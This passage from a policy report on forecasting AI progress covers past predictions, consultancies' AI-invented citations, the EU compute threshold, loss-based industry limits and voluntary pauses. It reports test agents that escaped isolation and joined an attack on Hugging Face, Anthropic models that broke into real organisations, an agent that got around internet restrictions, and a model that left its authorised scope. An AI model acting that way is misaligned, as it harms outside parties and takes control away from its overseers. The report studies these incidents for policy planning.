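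| LeCun (January 2022): no text-trained model will ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | A model that answers such questions correctly | Refuted as stated: chat models could do this by 2023 |
| Marcus (March 2022): larger models are starting to falter on reasoning and truthfulness | Large gains in later models | Refuted on reasoning; partly right on truthfulness |
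| Superforecasters (2022): a 2.3% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | A gold-medal score | It happened in July 2025 |
| Marcus (March 2024): several models at GPT-4's level by the end of the year, but no massive advance and no cure for hallucination | A clear leap beyond GPT-4 | Mostly right, though o1 was a large step in mathematics |
| Marcus (November 2024): language models have reached diminishing returns | Ability scores that keep rising as fast as before | Refuted on Epoch's index; true of loss, as scaling laws predict |
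| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (March 2025): AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | A lower share in September 2025 | Missed for programming as a whole; Anthropic reported about 80% of its own code in 2026 |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025): agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | A clearly lower score | Missed: the best was about 75% |
| Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025): progress will probably not run far ahead of the trend | A sharp break in time horizons | Roughly right, but somewhat too low |
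| Cotra (January 2026): the best 50% time horizon will be about 24 hours at the end of 2026 | A much longer or shorter horizon | Too low: about a working week by September |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors, because they all underestimated AI progress. Events that superforecasters give a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such event doesn't refute their forecasts by itself. But in the same 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they also gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that models had reached on MATH by 2025, and 7.2% to the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. AI experts did better but still gave each of these outcomes no more than a 25% chance.

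In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reports a similar problem with its current panel, saying recent scores suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, because an expert can underestimate AI's progress on tests and still be right that it will take decades to outperform the best accountants and lawyers at their actual jobs.

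The forecasts made after disappointing launches were the clearest test of whether a weak product signals a plateau. Marcus made his November 2024 claim after the reports about Orion. In March 2025, Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the size of investments in scaling, according to TechSpot. He thought the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off about a year earlier. His view fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's losses, but anyone who projected that stretch forward would not have predicted the drop in losses in 2026.

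Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, drew a more careful conclusion from GPT-5. Earlier in 2025 he had thought that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on METR's original tasks, so he lowered his odds of very fast progress. He also noted that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of three and a half hours in METR's later table would have grown to 27 hours by September 2026. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is longer by less than one doubling, a small difference given METR's error margins.

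The faster forecasts, by contrast, overestimated progress. In early 2026, a self-assessment of *AI 2027* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, superhuman coding would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028. The scenario's miss on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to the benchmark than to the models. Given the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found, a programmer who did everything correctly might have scored only about 84%.

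### Claims that are too vague or still open

Some of the most quoted claims don't belong in the table. "Deep learning is hitting a wall" includes no measure or date, and neither does "there is no wall", which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in November 2024. After GPT-5's release, Cal Newport suggested in the New Yorker that AI tools might make "steady but gradual advances", a phrase that could describe almost any rising curve. The AI100 panel expects the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five if the current pace is sustained, but gives no way to measure surprise.

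The most important open claim is that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. No number of failures can prove this claim, although a success could refute it. It is also unclear what "alone" excludes, because leading chat models already learn from images, train by reinforcement learning and use tools. If critics exclude such systems, nothing that developers are likely to build could refute the claim. If critics count them as language models, the claim covers a much wider range of future methods, and the proofs and experiments described earlier are far from ruling out all of them.

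A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, avoids most of these problems. It covers ten tasks, including writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide. A win for Marcus would be hard to reconcile with the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, though it wouldn't show that language models had reached a permanent limit.

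## What policymakers need to know

Officials have to sign contracts and write rules before anyone knows whether chat models will plateau. Some have already lost money by trusting a model's output too much, and AI companies have been surprised by models that could do more than their precautions allowed for. Most sensible choices don't depend on forecasting progress correctly, but some laws contain a forecast that is easy to miss, for example when they use a fixed amount of training compute as a proxy for ability.

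### When a government paid for false output

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. The 237-page report cost A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The errors included references to research papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

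Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show how this happened. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. It told the finance department about the AI before it told the client. At the employment department's demand, Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

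Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations both said the recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but the corrections took a long time. Deloitte replaced the report in September 2025, and the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026.

Citations are the kind of rare, arbitrary fact that models tend to get wrong, and even a low error rate is likely to leave some invented references in a long document. If a model invents 2% of references, a report with 150 of them has only a 5% chance of having none that are invented. Looking up every reference at five minutes each would take one person about 12 and a half hours, which would cost little compared with a fee of A$440,000.

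A year later, Deloitte had similar trouble with a A$166,000 report for Western Australia on merging three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors* relays the Guardian's finding that the report listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave their total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The report also included invented references. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) describes how members of the public found the errors before the government ordered Deloitte in October 2026 to redo the work. In November, the government suspended the firm from most state contracts for three months and demanded a full refund, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

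AI may not have caused every error in that report. Deloitte disclosed using it for research, summaries and proofreading, so the arithmetic errors may have come from a person or a spreadsheet. A government that checks only for invented references would miss them.

Other consultancies have had similar problems. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) reports that only 5 of 45 citations in a KPMG study led to real sources. It also describes an EY report that cited a McKinsey study invented by a finance blog months earlier. These findings come from GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software and benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a cited study exists. Of the big four firms, only Deloitte has admitted using AI. GPTZero also found that three chatbots repeated false claims from a PwC document as fact, so an unchecked report can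 mislead people who never read it.

### When precautions fell behind the models

Cybersecurity offers the best-documented examples of the opposite mistake. OpenAI grades how far each model could help with cyberattacks. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex says it treated that model as "High" in February 2026 as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top grade. A government that had begun a two-year programme in February to protect hospitals against "High" models would have been less than a third of the way through it.

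OpenAI's own precautions were also too weak. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

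That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly rather than underestimated its models, but the same mistake with a weaker model would probably have done no harm. Precautions that are good enough for one generation of models can fail with the next.

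Both companies knew more about their models than any regulator did and could still be surprised, so a ministry that relies on last year's published tests is likely to be surprised too.

### How a belief about scaling became law

AI progress overtook the European Union's AI Act while politicians were still writing it. The first draft regulated AI systems according to what people used them for. Then ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, recounts this history in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) and criticises the result for relying on one-dimensional measures.

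The main measure is a threshold in EU law, described on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as it stood on 27 July 2026. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

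The presumption is based on the idea behind scaling laws, that using more computing power in training produces a more capable model. This works well when developers all use similar methods. The Act's count covers everything a developer does to improve a model before release, and the table shows which ways of improving a system add to it.

| Improvement | Does it add to the count? |
|---|---|
| A larger pretraining run | Yes |
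| Reasoning training | Yes, but it can add a lot of ability for a small increase in the count |
| Text that another model generates for training | Yes |
| Better methods or cleaner data | No, and they can lower the computing a developer needs |
| Longer answers, more agents or a better harness | No |

As methods improve, the amount of computing used to train a model becomes a weaker guide to its ability. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the low end of the range given earlier, a developer in 2026 can do with 10^25 operations what would have taken 9 × 10^25 in 2024. At tenfold a year, the 2024 figure would be 10^27. A model just below the threshold today could therefore be much more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind. According to McCandlish, many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less than 10^26 operations, so even some leading models may not be very far above the threshold.

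The Commission's guidelines leave another gap for reasoning training. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and spends 9 × 10^24 teaching it to reason. The company stays below the limit, at 30%, even though the training might have transformed the model.

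The Act allows for these problems in several ways. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a 2024 Q&A from the European Commission, says the Commission could change the number or add other thresholds. As of late July 2026, the number was still 10^25.

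There is still good reason to measure the computing used to train a model, because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. They also recommend reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, which would be safer than waiting until someone notices it is out of date.

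Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying powerful models by combining several tests, such as MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, into a weighted score and comparing it with a reference model's. This would catch a capable model that was cheap to train. But the best open models with only 13 billion parameters already score 94% on MATH Level 5, so regulators would have to keep replacing the tests. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes considering how widely people use a model. A biased model of modest ability can do a lot of harm if millions of people rely on it, and neither its training compute nor its test scores would reveal that.

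### How official assessments describe the uncertainty

The main official assessments treat several futures as plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* says progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate before 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios to 2030 that it considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

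This is a fair summary of the evidence, but a finance ministry needs more than a list of plausible scenarios to set a budget. Such assessments would be more useful if they named the observations that would make each scenario more likely. For a stall, these could include several larger training runs that fail to lower loss, or a year in which time horizons barely grow. Officials could then update their plans as results arrived instead of waiting for the next report.

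The UK AI Security Institute measures trends that can be checked against later results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported newer models ahead of that trend. The rate matters for planning because tasks would be 2.8 times as long after a year if their length doubled every eight months, but eight times as long if it doubled every four.

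A measured trend can be wrong within months, but people can see the error and correct it. The institute's tests cover one field under controlled conditions, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can run a benefits office.

### A common limit based on loss

On 22 November 2026, in the essay that also published the company's losses, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. The industry would set a first limit using loss and other measurements, and decide in advance what developers must achieve before passing it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning models write out.

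OpenAI's chief scientist thinks industry-wide AI limits are urgent because AI could produce a rush of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up. But his essay doesn't specify a first limit or a starting date, as Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the essay doesn't specify who would verify compliance. Sam Altman supports the idea, and neither outlet found a public response from other developers in the first days.

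A limit on loss would fix one weakness of the EU's threshold. If a developer uses a better method to get a stronger base model from the same amount of computing, the model's loss falls, but the Act's count of computing stays the same. But loss doesn't reflect reasoning training, as Pachocki acknowledges. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.90 in 2024, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on ability.

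Regulators also couldn't set loss limits 0.05 apart and expect each step to allow the same increase in risk, because equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains in ability. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this objection to several common measures of AI progress, including loss.

Companies now measure loss on different texts, so a shared limit would need a common text and something like Taylor and McCoy's correction for tokenizers. If the common text is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. If an independent body keeps it secret, developers have to let that body run their most valuable models, or trust it to send them the text. Microsoft's test on OpenAI's code shows that two companies can arrange a comparison when both want one, but a company that wanted to hide its progress would be much less cooperative.

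Even if every company were tested on the same text, a company could submit an older or deliberately weakened model, so an inspector would need to confirm that the tested model is the company's strongest. Computing leaves more physical traces, such as chips and electricity use, though these don't reveal exactly what a company trained. A workable agreement would therefore probably need a limit on loss, a measure of computing used and direct tests of dangerous abilities, since each can miss what another would catch.

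### Flat curves that developers chose

If developers agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70, their losses would flatten there, and anyone unaware of the agreement could mistake this for a sign that scaling had stopped working.

OpenAI has already slowed down by choice. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal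 tests, according to Reuters. Earlier in September, Pachocki had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Infobae.

These pauses were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A longer pause would be visible on charts that plot models by release date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and every leading company holds back its new models for three months, the best model on sale will be about 44% below the trend, even though its developers may have lost no ability. The August pause was in reinforcement learning, so it would more likely affect test scores than the loss of base models.

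Officials shouldn't accept every claim of voluntary restraint, because a company disappointed by its new model could say it is holding the model back for safety. Outsiders still can't tell which explanation for the missing Claude 3.5 Opus was right. A regulator with access to unreleased models could check such claims. It should also distinguish a pause from a failure to make a model dependable. GPT-6.1 may have been more capable than its predecessor, but OpenAI's customers couldn't use it because it didn't stay within its instructions.

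### Policies for three futures

The table compares some common policies under three futures. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in this report, and an agency could reasonably reach different ones.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady gains | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check references, quotations and sums in AI-assisted work | Needed for as long as errors remain common | Can become lighter where measured error rates fall | Needs more software, because people can't read all the output |
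| Test systems on the agency's own tasks and repeat after updates | Finds the work that today's models do well | Shows when a model can take on more | Needed much more often |
| Strengthen defences against cyberattacks | Useful against abilities that already exist | Useful | Urgent, and hard to do late |
| Give an independent tester access to unreleased models | Helps confirm that progress has slowed | Gives some months of warning | May give the only warning |
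| Write a computing threshold into law with no review | Ages slowly, unless methods keep getting cheaper | Out of date within a few years | Out of date within months |
| Cut staff now because better models are coming | Leaves work undone | Depends on the timing | May save money, but leaves fewer people to check the work |

Checking, testing, stronger defences and independent access make sense in all three futures, while a fixed threshold and early staff cuts make sense only if the official has guessed the right one. An agency can still cut staff after a model has performed well on the agency's own work. Waiting until then loses some savings if progress is fast but avoids a much larger mistake if it isn't.

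Preparing for a gain in capability can be worthwhile even if the gain is unlikely. Suppose better defences cost €2 million, a successful attack would cost €50 million, and the defences would stop half of such attacks. The defences are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 8%. An official who thinks a plateau is the most likely outcome could still easily put the chance of an attack above 8%.

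A plateau at the frontier would also not stop abilities from spreading. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $1 million in computing this year would cost $25,000 next year and $625 the year after. This estimate is much higher than most estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency, partly because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, and the trend may not continue. But even a tenfold annual fall would let many more people afford this year's most expensive abilities in two years.

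OpenAI's post similarly separates policies that depend on how AI develops from those that don't. It describes one view in which AI develops like earlier technologies and another in which it advances faster than society can adapt. In either case, it recommends measuring AI's effects as they happen and building up defences, like the security software and emergency response teams developed for the internet. It also argues that AI at roughly its 2025 level should face almost no additional regulation. OpenAI has a financial interest in that conclusion, and the Deloitte case shows that a model can cause trouble for a government without being especially powerful.

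### Questions to ask about any claim

Companies trying to sell a system and critics trying to dismiss one both tend to quote a single number. An official can usually find out what it is worth by asking five things:

- Which model produced the result? A product name isn't enough, because the version on sale may be weaker, or have more safeguards, than the version in the test. The official should also ask whether the supplier can change the model during the contract.
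- What harness did it use, and how much computing? GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much this can matter. If the agency won't have the same set-up, it should ask for results from the one it will have.
- How often did it succeed, and who checked? A system that completes long tasks half the time may be dependable only on much shorter ones. A benefits office also needs to know what the failures looked like and whether its staff would notice them.
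- When did the test take place? A failure from 2024 may have disappeared, and so may a safety margin. The official should look for a repeat of the test on a current model before relying on either.
- Who ran the test, and what could they see? Developers have the best access but also a reason to choose flattering results, while outside testers may have to work with evidence the company has selected. If the decision is important, the agency should have someone independent repeat the test on its own cases, including some that the supplier has never seen.
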